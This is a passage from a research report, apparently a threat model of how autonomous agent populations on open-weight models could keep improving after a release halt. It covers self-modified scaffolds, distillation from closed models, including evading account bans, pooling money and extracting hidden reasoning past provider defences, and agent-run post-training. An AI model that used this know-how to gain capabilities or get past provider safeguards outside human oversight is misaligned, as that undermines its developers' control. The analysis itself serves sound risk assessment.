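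Scaffold changes worked much better on unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal while playing. Wang and Zhu's team let agents change their memory, tools and procedures during each game. Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose to 77.5, from 43.3 with a fixed scaffold, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose to 38.2 from 21.1. Both kinds of run had a budget of 2,000 actions. In one game, Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100 when it could write its own tools, such as one that compared successive screens.

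These scaffolds suited a single game, so the gains are not evidence of a better general scaffold. The gains are still relevant to agents that spend weeks in one unfamiliar environment, such as a company's computer system or an online market, because those agents could write tools for it and keep using them. The games also gave frequent feedback. An agent that learned only after a month whether its plan had worked would find it harder to tell which changes to keep.

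### One model in different scaffolds

The clearest way to measure scaffold progress is to run an old model in newer scaffolds, because the weights cannot account for any of the change. Experiments that run one model in several scaffolds of about the same age come close to this, but they can't show how much scaffolds improve over several years.

| Model and test | Scores in different scaffolds |
|---|---|
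| GPT-5.6 Terra, 25 ARC-AGI-3 games | 4.6 in Codex; 21.1 in a scaffold for visual games; 38.2 when it could also change that scaffold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, research questions | 34 in the 49-line scaffold; 93 in Codex; 90 in its own |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 78 in the 49-line scaffold; 80 in Codex; 78 in its own |

The first row comes from Wang and Zhu's team and the others from Xu. With the same weights, changing the scaffold changed the score by 59 points on the research test and 2 on the software test. In the research test, the simple scaffold passed on search results too long for the model to read, and 65 tasks crashed. Once the agent's new scaffold shortened the results, the model answered 57 of those 65 correctly. The software problems had no such obstacle, and the model did almost as well with a 49-line scaffold as with a company's product. A population using an established scaffold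 would already have removed most obstacles of this kind, so large gains would probably come mainly from new kinds of work.

Scaffold improvements can also pass between models. In tests by Ullah and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini scored 65% with guidance that GPT-5.4 had written for itself, 10 points more than with its own guidance. GPT-5.4-mini's guidance raised GPT-5.4 from 49% to 62%. The two models are closely related, so these results may overstate how well guidance would transfer between different companies' models. Transfer matters because a release halt would stop developers from publishing weights but wouldn't stop anyone from publishing scaffolds. People could keep improving scaffolds using ever stronger closed models, and the agents could download the improved scaffolds.

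A scaffold can also hold a model back. On the bank's customer service tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.4% in the 49-line scaffold and 46.0% in Codex. This may be because engineers write rules to compensate for a weak model's mistakes, and those rules get in the way of a stronger one. The evidence for this is thin. The weaker GLM-5.3-Flash lost even more on the same tasks when it moved to Claude Code, falling from 51.4% to 43.2%, and these differences come from few tasks. Xu does cite research in which the strongest models gained less from scaffold updates than mid-strength ones did.

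The problem would be smaller for a population whose weights never changed. Developers have to revise their scaffolds whenever a new model arrives, whereas these agents could keep fitting theirs to the same model for years. They would have to watch for the opposite mismatch, in software written for newer closed models that relies on abilities their own model lacks.

### How long the improvement could continue

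*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, 2026) argues that an agent revising its work gets diminishing returns as long as the set of changes it can reach stays the same. Rewriting the scaffold can enlarge that set, so progress might speed up again without any change to the weights. Bobadilla-Suarez still expects fixed weights to impose a ceiling eventually. He proposes an experiment to test the idea but has not run it. His data, from a public coding benchmark, show the gain from each extra round of revision shrinking towards zero, although the remaining tasks also get harder.

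The results of longer runs fit the first part of his argument. Ullah and colleagues' method stopped after eight batches, or 128 tasks. When they continued it to fourteen batches for comparison, the best later version solved 45 of the 80 test tasks instead of 44. By then, most additions repeated advice already in the guidance.

Xu's experiment gives some support to the second part. After five rounds, he moved two of the models to a new benchmark that included images and video, which revealed new faults. In two more rounds, their scores on the new tasks rose by 10.4 and 17.0 points, mostly because they changed how the scaffold handled images. But GPT-5.6 Sol's average on the first five benchmarks then fell by 2.7 points, because one of its new rules made a category of earlier tasks impossible.

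Accumulated notes are of limited help because the model has to find and read the relevant ones. In the SelfOp experiments, guidance grew from about 120 words to several thousand. When the method did not distinguish new advice from old, it added duplicates and scores eventually declined. The weights still determine how well agents choose among their stored notes and tools. A population could partly avoid this problem by keeping a separate scaffold for each kind of work, but it would have to maintain them all.

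Scaffold changes can also give RL more successes to learn from. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026), a single model alternates between improving its scaffold and training with RL, and it searches for the next scaffold using the tasks it never solved during training. If a new tool leads to even a few successes on those tasks, GRPO can reinforce them. The agents could then improve past the point where either method stalls on its own. *SoL-Pi* (2026) instead uses scaffold search to make agents use fewer tokens without losing performance, and reports preliminary evidence that the savings carry over to held-out tasks. If agents pay for their own computing, halving the cost of an attempt would let them make twice as many attempts on the same budget.

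## Distillation from closed models

Reinforcement learning and better scaffolds both stall on a task that the model never solves. A stronger model's solution can get the agents past that point. After releases stop, the agents could still look for a stronger model among the closed ones.

### What a teacher's output contains

In the simplest form of distillation, the student goes through supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. The training software shows it a task and the beginning of the teacher's answer, then adjusts the weights to make the teacher's next token more likely. It does this for every token, which reduces a quantity known as the loss:

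loss = −Σ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the task, *y*ₜ is the teacher's token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the student assigns to that token. A token assigned 99% probability adds 0.01 to the loss, while one assigned 0.1% adds 6.9. Training therefore changes the student most at the teacher tokens it was least likely to produce.

Suppose a proof needs three unusual steps, and the student takes each one once in 1,000 attempts. It would complete the proof about once in a billion attempts, so RL that rewards only complete proofs would in practice never have a success to reward. A teacher's proof contains all three steps, and the student can start learning them from one example. Public text and feedback from tools also bring in outside information, but the agents have to work out how to use it. Of the three routes, only distillation brings in the finished work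 of a more capable model, and with it abilities the population has never had.

How much the student learns depends on what the agents can get from the teacher. The final answer to an AIME problem carries at most about 10 bits, enough to pick out one of 1,000 numbers. It doesn't show how to solve the problem, although the agents could use it to score their own attempts. A reasoning trace might run to 5,000 tokens, and would carry 1,500 bits if each token surprised the student by 0.3 bits on average. Many of those bits concern only wording, but others show which approaches the teacher tried and how it checked the result. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, traces can contain information that the final answer leaves out, and the company therefore hides them from users.

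The difference is smaller for agents' work. When a closed model repairs a program, the user normally sees the commands it ran, the files it changed and the tests it repeated. That record shows much of the method, even without the reasoning between the steps.

A teacher can also grade the student's attempts. Choosing the better of two gives at most one bit of information, and ranking eight gives about 15. That is much less than a trace provides, but it could let a population practise work that has no verifier, such as writing reports or dealing with clients. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the example of converting a large program to another programming language, where only a very capable model can judge whether every connected feature still works. But the teacher can only choose among attempts the student has made, so grading alone has the same problem as other RL when every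 attempt fails.

CNAS also describes using a teacher model to write practice tasks and remove errors from training data. Both could help with the repetition and unchecked answers that made performance decline in several self-play experiments.

### Corrections to the student's own attempts

A student model trained only on a teacher's solutions learns only from situations that a strong model gets into. It will make mistakes that the teacher would not, and its training examples may never show how to recover from them.

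Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, describes a method that trains the student on its own attempts instead. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token in the same place. The training software then penalises each token by

ln(*p*_student / *p*_teacher)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the penalty is 4.1. If the teacher would have given it 0.7, the penalty is about −0.15, which is a small reward. The average penalty over many attempts measures how far the student's behaviour departs from the teacher's. Unlike GRPO, this method can penalise one fatal mistake and leave the good steps around it almost untouched.

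Alibaba compared the two approaches in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), starting from an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on a larger model's answers.

| Further training | GPU-hours | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 55.0 | 90.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6 | 90.0 |
| Corrections to the student's own attempts | 1,800 | 74.4 | 93.3 |

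The corrections produced a larger gain than RL with a tenth of the computing. Alibaba also interpreted the last column as a sign that distillation, unlike RL, had widened the range of problems the model could solve. That would support Yue and colleagues, who found the same for a student of DeepSeek-R1. But AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between 90.0 and 93.3 is one problem. The table is much better evidence that distillation is efficient than that it gives a model new abilities.

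Alibaba owned the teacher and could read its probabilities. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the leading developers, explains that people who distil without permission often have only the teacher's outputs. They can ask the teacher for a written correction, but a comment on a whole answer costs more and gives less information than a score for every token. The agents could use the full method only with an open-weight teacher. For example, K3.1 Pro could teach a small model that runs on home computers, but this would not give the population a model better than K3.1 Pro.

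### From copied style to copied skill

Early attempts to copy closed models succeeded mostly in appearance. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of model output, mainly from conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT that users had shared. Human raters judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But in tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that were rare in their training data.

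On a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, the 13-billion-parameter starting model got 20% right and ChatGPT got 31%. After training on the broad collection of conversations, the model got only 15%. It had learned to write fluent, confident answers without learning the facts. When the researchers instead trained it on ChatGPT's answers to questions of the same kind, it got 27%. In this test, imitation helped only when the training data targeted the skill being measured. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers who wanted to match closed models should build better base models.

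DeepSeek's R1 paper of January 2025 gave a much more favourable result. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems with R1's full traces. To test whether a smaller model could do as well without these examples, it also ran RL for more than 10,000 steps on Qwen2.5-32B, one of the same starting models. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt. GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

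| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B after RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled model came much closer to the teacher than the RL-trained model did. DeepSeek's RL run may not have been the best possible, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Later in 2025, another group used an improved RL method, DAPO, on the same starting model and reached 50 on AIME, still more than 20 points behind the distilled model.

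This comparison leaves out the cost of making the teacher, a model with 671 billion parameters that had gone through extensive RL. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was an economical way to make a smaller model stronger, but that going beyond the current frontier might still take stronger base models and larger RL runs. A population could therefore use distillation to follow closed developers even if it couldn't train frontier models itself.

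Part of the gain from distillation is ability the student already had. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a finished release, on 1,000 problems with reasoning traces from one of Google's closed Gemini models. This took about 7 GPU-hours and raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Using 59,000 examples instead raised it to 53.3%, which is one more problem solved. A thousand solutions can hardly contain enough new mathematics to explain the gain, so the model probably learned to reason at length and check its work, using knowledge from pretraining.

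Current open-weight models already include that easy improvement, so agents trying to improve one would need examples of skills it lacks, and probably far more than a thousand of them.

### Small students and distant teachers

A student's size also limits how much it can learn from a teacher. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge and colleagues at Apple used models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion training tokens. They found that they could predict a student's final loss from its size, the amount of text it trained on and the teacher's loss. Distillation beat ordinary training when the teacher already existed and the student had limited text or compute. With enough of both, ordinary training caught up, so in these experiments distillation helped a student reach its limit faster but did not raise that limit.

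Improving the teacher helped the student only until the teacher was too far ahead, after which further improvement made the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. For a population with fixed weights, it would mean that stronger closed teachers eventually stop helping, even if the population still has access to them.

These experiments covered pretraining, and the student saw the teacher's probabilities for every token. The finding that ordinary training catches up also assumes a large supply of text at the right level. Ordinary English is plentiful, but worked solutions to month-long software projects are much scarcer. The exact formula therefore may not apply to agents that fine-tune a large released model on a closed model's text.

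In experiments with text, a stronger teacher did not always produce a better student. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that models with up to 3 billion parameters often learned more from short, simple solutions or from a smaller teacher than from a strong model's long reasoning. *OpenThoughts* (2025) compared teachers for a 7-billion-parameter student and found that it learned more from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, than from DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on the tests. Long reasoning from a strong teacher may skip steps that the student cannot fill in.

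Agents confined to home computers would reach this limit first. A model with a few billion parameters may learn little more from a closed model than from K3.1 Pro or something even smaller. K3.1 Pro is far larger, so it is better able to learn from the best closed models, but only agents with much more expensive machines could train it.

### What hidden reasoning adds

On 20 November 2026, OpenAI published an internal study of how much a student model gains from seeing its teacher's hidden reasoning. OpenAI trained copies of the same pretrained model on a teacher's coding and defensive cybersecurity work, then tested them on cyber benchmarks. The skills used to find and repair flaws can also help an attacker, so harmless-looking examples may still pass on dangerous ability.

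OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared two student models. One trained on what an ordinary user sees, including the teacher's final responses, reasoning summaries and tool use. The other trained on the teacher's exact reasoning traces. After supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on exact traces usually did better. After further training with reinforcement learning, it stayed ahead only at the largest inference budget tested, when it could use the most computing on a task. At smaller budgets, the student trained on summaries did better.

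OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning traces can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* accurately describes an advantage from exact traces that persisted at higher compute budgets, but omits that the advantage reversed at smaller ones. One possible reason is that exact traces teach a student model to reason at length, which helps when it has plenty of compute, but otherwise it may run out before it finishes.

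For an agent population, the result suggests that hiding traces protects some abilities much better than others. The traces may still matter for a long and difficult security task, where an agent can use a lot of computing on one target. For routine work that needs little computing, agents with only the visible output might do just as well, as long as they could run the RL afterwards. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) also found that some defences that seemed effective immediately after distillation failed once the student had further RL.

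Both of OpenAI's student models learned from the teacher, so the study measures the effect of adding the traces, not the total effect of distillation. Both also started from a pretrained model, so either might be weaker than an existing finished release.

### The campaigns and the defences

Most of the evidence for large-scale distillation from closed models comes from the companies that sell them. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, the main targets were reasoning, coding and tool use, and DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for use in RL. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax redirected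 nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It claims that even a third of that would be larger "by orders of magnitude" than the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning. A third would actually be 8 to 21 times as large. The shares were very unequal, which suggests that MiniMax made a very large effort and DeepSeek a fairly small one. DeepSeek's exchanges were less than 1% of the total, or fewer than 4 billion tokens by the same estimate.

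OpenAI reported a separate case in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September. In early July, it noticed attempts to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. It counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and had stopped the campaign by 28 July. Tom's Hardware notes in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* that the attempts did not necessarily succeed and that OpenAI gave no success rate.

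OpenAI said that people working for Moonshot were responsible for a core part of the activity, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for this. Moonshot had denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

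Independent researchers have found suggestive evidence that K3 was distilled from closed models. According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, K3's outputs on certain prompts were strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and the American model Inkling showed no such similarity to Claude. The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Similar text could have reached K3 in other ways, such as from the web.

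The American government has sided with the companies. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned of industrial-scale distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that they advised providers to detect distillation campaigns, share information about them and change their models' responses when they suspect one. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the allegations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique.

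OpenAI has strengthened its protection of hidden reasoning. In an internal test, automated attackers tried to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer. They succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. OKDIARIO reports that the attacks came from six models. In a second test, which targeted the reasoning behind the answer in progress, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

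If those rates applied to every request, collecting the 600,000 reasoning examples that DeepSeek used would have taken about 1.1 million requests before the change and 300 million after it. 300 million is almost 20 times the total number of exchanges in the three campaigns that Anthropic reported. So the defence could make it impractical to collect traces on a large scale, even though it isn't perfect. But OpenAI designed both the defence and the test, and people may find approaches that its automated attackers did not try. The change also doesn't hide final answers, summaries or tool use, and OpenAI's own student model learned a good deal from these.

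### How much distillation matters

The companies making these accusations stand to gain from them. Open-weight models compete with their products at much lower prices. Anthropic also supports American limits on chip exports to China, and it argues that Chinese progress depends in significant part on abilities taken from American models. If so, the limits look more effective than the quality of Chinese models would suggest. These interests don't make the reports false, and Anthropic describes how it identified each company, but outsiders can't inspect the records behind its claims.

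CNAS argues that distillation must be worthwhile, because companies that put so much effort into it for nothing would be making "a remarkable strategic error". Their effort is good evidence that they expected a benefit, but not of how large the benefit was. CNAS admits that measuring it directly would mean training the same large model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do best on science and programming tests, but this could be because their developers copied those skills or because they put more of their own effort into them.

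ByteDance says it does not use distillation. Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training there, explained why in a December 2026 speech reproduced in IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026). He expects models to do more of their reasoning in a form that people can't read, which would make their traces less useful for training a student model. He also says that distillation hides how good a developer's own pretraining is, so the team never learns how to make progress independently.

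Zhu says that adding a few trillion tokens of good distilled data to post-training quickly makes a model much better, and that this is the easiest way to release a fairly strong model within months. His main objection to distillation would hardly matter to agents that wanted a better model soon and did not plan to overtake the frontier. His prediction about unreadable reasoning matters more, because it implies that this source of data could shrink even if providers never improved their defences.

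*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) reports a small experiment by CTGT, a company that sells specialised models. CTGT trained an American open-weight model on financial reasoning, with a stronger Chinese model as the teacher. The model improved, but a version that learned from its own outputs reached the same score, so the stronger teacher had apparently contributed nothing that the student could not produce itself. The experiment covers one narrow subject, and CTGT has a commercial interest in the result, but it shows why distillation experiments need a self-taught student for comparison.

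These doubts are compatible with DeepSeek's large gains. Qwen2.5-32B was far behind R1 and had never had R1's kind of training, so it had much to learn. K3.1 Pro has already had extensive RL and is only about three months behind the frontier. If Moonshot did use closed models' outputs, K3.1 Pro has also already learned some of what a population would hope to copy. Its first gains from distillation would therefore probably be much smaller than DeepSeek's and concentrated in skills where closed models have a clear lead. The possible gain would grow as the frontier advanced, at least until K3.1 Pro was too far behind its teachers to learn well from them.

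### What an agent population could obtain

A population of agents would probably find it easier to raise the money for distillation than to get access to closed models. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a dataset the size of the one used for R1's supervised fine-tuning would cost $64,000, or 64 cents each for 100,000 agents. Even 400 billion tokens would cost $4 million, or $40 each. These figures exclude the cost of training and assume the agents could agree to pool their money.

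Getting accounts would be harder for agents than for a company, which has staff, bank accounts, business partners and a legal address. Agents have to pass identity checks, which models struggled with in RepliBench. OpenAI says it now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week because of distillation. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that when Anthropic banned accounts in the distillation campaigns it discovered, others replaced them within hours. A population without a company's resources would have more trouble replacing banned accounts, and a banned agent could also lose a service it used for paid work.

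Agents might not need as many outputs as a company, however. MiniMax's product had to compete on many kinds of task, while a population of agents mainly needs the skills that earn money or keep it running. Gudibande and colleagues found that student models learned a narrow skill much more easily than a broad one. The agents could also concentrate on tasks with a verifier, discard the teacher's mistakes and train only on solutions that their own model could not find. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the result depends on the computing available for training as well as on the number of outputs, so a small, well-chosen collection would save money on both outputs and training.

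A provider can ban the agents to stop them from collecting more outputs, but they would keep what they had already learned. One successful group could improve the whole population by sharing its weights. CNAS similarly notes that once one Chinese developer has distilled a closed model into an open-weight one, its rivals can freely learn from the result. A release halt would end this indirect access to closed models' skills, so the agents would have to do the distillation themselves or rely on material that others had published.

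Much of that material is available without an account. Hugging Face's *open-r1*, an open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, produced a public set of about 220,000 mathematics problems with R1's solutions. The OpenThoughts researchers published 1.2 million examples with reasoning by QwQ-32B, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 53% on AIME 2025, about 15 points more than the model of similar size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Muennighoff and colleagues also published their 1,000 examples, which contain reasoning traces from a closed Gemini model. Once people have copied these collections, removing the originals does not remove the copies.

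The teachers in these collections are old, though. R1, QwQ-32B and the early Gemini reasoning models are all much weaker than K3.1 Pro, which would learn little from imitating them. The collections would mainly help agents running small models, or supply problems for a stronger model to practise on. Downloading all of them would give the population a one-time improvement, probably a small one for the strongest models.

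New collections of closed-model outputs could improve open models more than existing collections can. A halt on publishing weights would not stop researchers or companies from publishing the outputs of newer closed models, even where a provider's terms forbid training on those outputs. People also publish code they wrote with closed models, so agents that train on recent public software will learn from those models' work without contacting a provider. That software seldom includes the reasoning or failed attempts behind it.

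## Whether agents can carry out their own post-training

People planned nearly all the training runs described so far. A population of agents would itself have to find data, write training code, notice when a run has gone wrong and choose which checkpoint to keep. Several research groups tested agents on this in 2026, almost always with small base models.

### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a base model and ten hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor to raise the model's score on one test. The four base models had 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The seven tests covered school and competition mathematics, science, programming, creative writing, health advice and function calling, which means writing a correctly formed command for a tool. The agents could search the web and use any training method, but they started without code or data.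 The rules forbade training on the test questions or submitting a different model.

The base models start at an overall score of 7.5%, and their developers' finished releases score 51.1%. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%. The tests are weighted so that closing the whole gap on any one of them adds about 6 points to the overall score. More than a third of the agent's gain came from function calling, which depends largely on getting a format right.

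Much of the other improvement probably came from format too. The base models scored 18.1% without any training when the prompt contained a few worked examples, and only five of the 22 combinations of model and scaffold beat that score. *EvoMaster* (2026) describes a typical case, in which an agent trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on science questions. The first version copied the instructions from the prompt and never gave an answer, so it scored zero on a sample of 20 questions. After the agent changed the format of the training examples, the model scored 30.1% on the full test. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model may not have learned much science.

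The agents running on open-weight models are the most similar to the population this report considers, and they scored poorly. GLM-5 reached 13.9%, Kimi K2.5 10.3% and MiniMax M2.5 9.5%. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 7.2%, slightly below the untrained models. A population relying on any of these agents would have gotten better results by writing a better prompt for the base models than by training them.

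### How quickly open-weight agents improved

*TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, reports scores for newer agents on the same benchmark. The table combines them with those of Rank and colleagues.

| Developer | Rank and colleagues | *TrainExplorer* |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (open) | GLM-4.7: 7.5; GLM-5: 13.9 | GLM-5.2: 31.7 |
| Moonshot (open) | Kimi K2 Thinking: 7.2; Kimi K2.5: 10.3 | Kimi K3: 32.0 |
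| Anthropic (closed) | Claude Opus 4.5: 17.1; Opus 4.6: 23.2 | Opus 4.7: 28.6; Opus 4.8: 32.9 |
| OpenAI (closed) | GPT-5.2: 21.4; GPT-5.4: 20.2 | GPT-5.5: 27.2; GPT-5.6 Sol: 36.2 |

The open-weight agents more than doubled their scores and nearly caught up with Opus 4.8. Some of the gain may come from a better scaffold, because the older GLM and Kimi models ran in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, and the newer ones ran in Claude Code. The scaffold can matter a great deal, since GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in OpenCode.

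Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, just by teaching the base models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought going much further would take distillation, reinforcement learning or new methods. The open-weight agents have therefore caught up mostly on what should be the easier part. But formatting doesn't explain all of the improvement. Models trained by Kimi K3 solved 62% of the programming problems, compared with 32% for the base models with worked examples. In competition mathematics, they reached 12%, compared with 5% for the base models and 29% for the finished releases.

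The ranking of the top agents is sensitive to a single result. Kimi K3's models scored 9.7% on function calling, while GPT-5.6 Sol's scored 94.4%. If Kimi K3 had matched that score, it would have ranked above GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

### Giving the agents better tools

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin et al., 2026) gave agents ready-made procedures for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records. The procedures encode in software what experienced engineers know, such as checking the exact format of a test before building the training data. With them, GPT-5.4's score rose from 23.2% to 26.9%, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 12.1% to 19.6%. GPT-5.4's gain is hard to interpret because its score without the procedures varies from 19.0% to 23.2% between papers. DeepSeek's gain is twice as large, so it is less likely to be noise.

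When Yu and colleagues removed the procedures one at a time, removing the training procedure lowered performance the most. GPT-5.4's score on one base model fell from 32.6% to 20.2%, which was worse than with none of the procedures. Even with all of them, only 7 of 111 cycles of training and testing produced an improvement worth keeping. Yu and colleagues also found that smaller agents, such as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, performed poorly, so agents confined to cheap machines might depend on others in the population to do the training.

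Other tools have helped open-weight agents more. *ANDES* (2026) gave GLM-4.7 a tool for producing synthetic training data. With the tool, the agent's training brought Qwen3-1.7B to 30.4%, compared with 7.1% without it, and Qwen3-4B to 40.2%, compared with 14.7%. With no change to its weights, GLM-4.7 went from being among the weakest agents in the original benchmark to being about as good as a much newer model. If a stronger model wrote some of the synthetic data, part of this gain is distillation.

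*TrainExplorer* addresses agents' tendency to keep adjusting their first idea. It gives GLM-5.2 a library of more than 300 research papers, from which one agent picks suitable training methods. Other agents then change one part of the process at a time, so they can tell which change caused an improvement. GLM-5.2 switched strategy 9.5% of the time in Claude Code and 37.5% with these additions. Its score rose from 31.7% to 39.0%, above GPT-5.6 Sol's 36.2%, although almost half of the gain came from function calling.

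As with other scaffolds, a release halt would not stop people from improving and sharing these tools. But all these agents still score well below the finished releases' 51.1%, and they train a separate model for each task, while a finished release does all seven with one set of weights.

### Athanor

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task with far more computing. Four agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 had to turn Qwen3-4B-Base into a single model that did well on six kinds of task. They worked for 104 hours, each with eight processors. They could use public datasets and models they had trained themselves, but not a teacher model, and people gave them no research advice.

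The agents could see their scores on a development set of tests. They did not know that Zhou and colleagues had a second set, which measured the same abilities with different questions. The table compares the result with the base model and with three finished Alibaba releases of the same size.

| Model | Development tests | Held-out tests | Held-out mathematics | Held-out logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
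| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.9 | 9.2 | 4.3 | 10.3 |
| The agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 | 33.3 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 66.5 | 47.9 | 42.5 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B (hybrid) | 73.3 | 50.6 | 50.3 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 80.5 | 63.0 | 60.5 | 92.0 |

The agents' model matched Alibaba's instruct release, which answers without a separate reasoning phase, on both the development and held-out tests. The held-out result makes it unlikely that the agents had merely fitted the model to the development questions. Their model was much better than the instruct release at simulated household tasks, which require a series of actions, but worse at mathematics and logic. Without the household tasks, it would have trailed by about 4 points under the shorter answer limits used during the campaign.

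The comparison with the instruct release also favors the agents' model, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Alibaba's Thinking release, which does the same, scored 13 points higher than the agents' model on the development tests and 15 points higher on the held-out ones.

Before the agents started, people built the system that ran the jobs, scored the models and removed test questions from the data, and they supplied basic training code. That code alone, run once with its default settings, raised the development score from 16.1 to 36.4. The agents then raised it to 66.1 under the campaign's limits.

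### Four stages of training

Zhou and colleagues recorded the whole campaign and traced the final model back to the base model. The table shows the best development score at each stage among the checkpoints that went into the final model, and the processor time for the steps that Zhou and colleagues list.

| Stage | Score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public examples | 49.7 | 185 |
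| Reinforcement learning with GRPO | 61.7 | 306 |
| Merging checkpoints from different agents | 65.5 | 0 |
| Training on the models' own best answers | 66.1 | 149 |

In the first stage, the agents fine-tuned the base model on several hundred thousand examples, mostly reasoning traces from a stronger model. The resulting models often got stuck in loops, repeating themselves, because the evaluation software always picked the most likely next token on five of the six tests. GRPO did not fix this at first because its practice attempts picked tokens partly at random and so rarely looped. One agent worked this out by reading the failed answers. It made a quarter of the attempts always pick the most likely token, which gave GRPO loops to penalise. On a small validation set, the number of loops fell from 86 to 18. After the agent also rebuilt its practice problems, its model's score rose from 49.7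 to 57.3. The other three agents soon copied the change to the attempts.

The methods were all well known, but the agent diagnosed an unexpected problem and found a fix that worked, which is better evidence of research skill than the final score.

In the last stage, the merged model answered each practice problem four times, and the agents trained it on the shortest correct answer, hoping to stop it from running out of space on long logic puzzles. This didn't help with those puzzles, because the model rarely solved the large ones and so produced few correct answers to learn from. The disputes over RL involve the same limit on how much a model can learn from its own successes.

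### Merging checkpoints

Merging combines several trained versions of one model by averaging their weights, number by number. If training moved a particular weight from 0.50 to 0.54 in one version and to 0.58 in another, the merged model gets 0.56. The agents also pushed the result further in the direction that training had taken it:

new weights = base + *f* × (average − base)

With *f* at 1.3, the weight in the example becomes 0.50 + 1.3 × 0.06, or 0.578. Raising *f* made the model better at logic but also made it lose some knowledge.

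Merging the agents' models gave modest gains for almost no extra compute. Two agents' models that each scored 59.6 were merged into one that scored 61.8. A weighted average of three agents' models scored 63.3, and the best extrapolation scored 65.5. No single agent's training had got beyond 61.7. From the 21st hour onwards, every record-setting checkpoint was either a merge of several agents' models or trained from such a merge.

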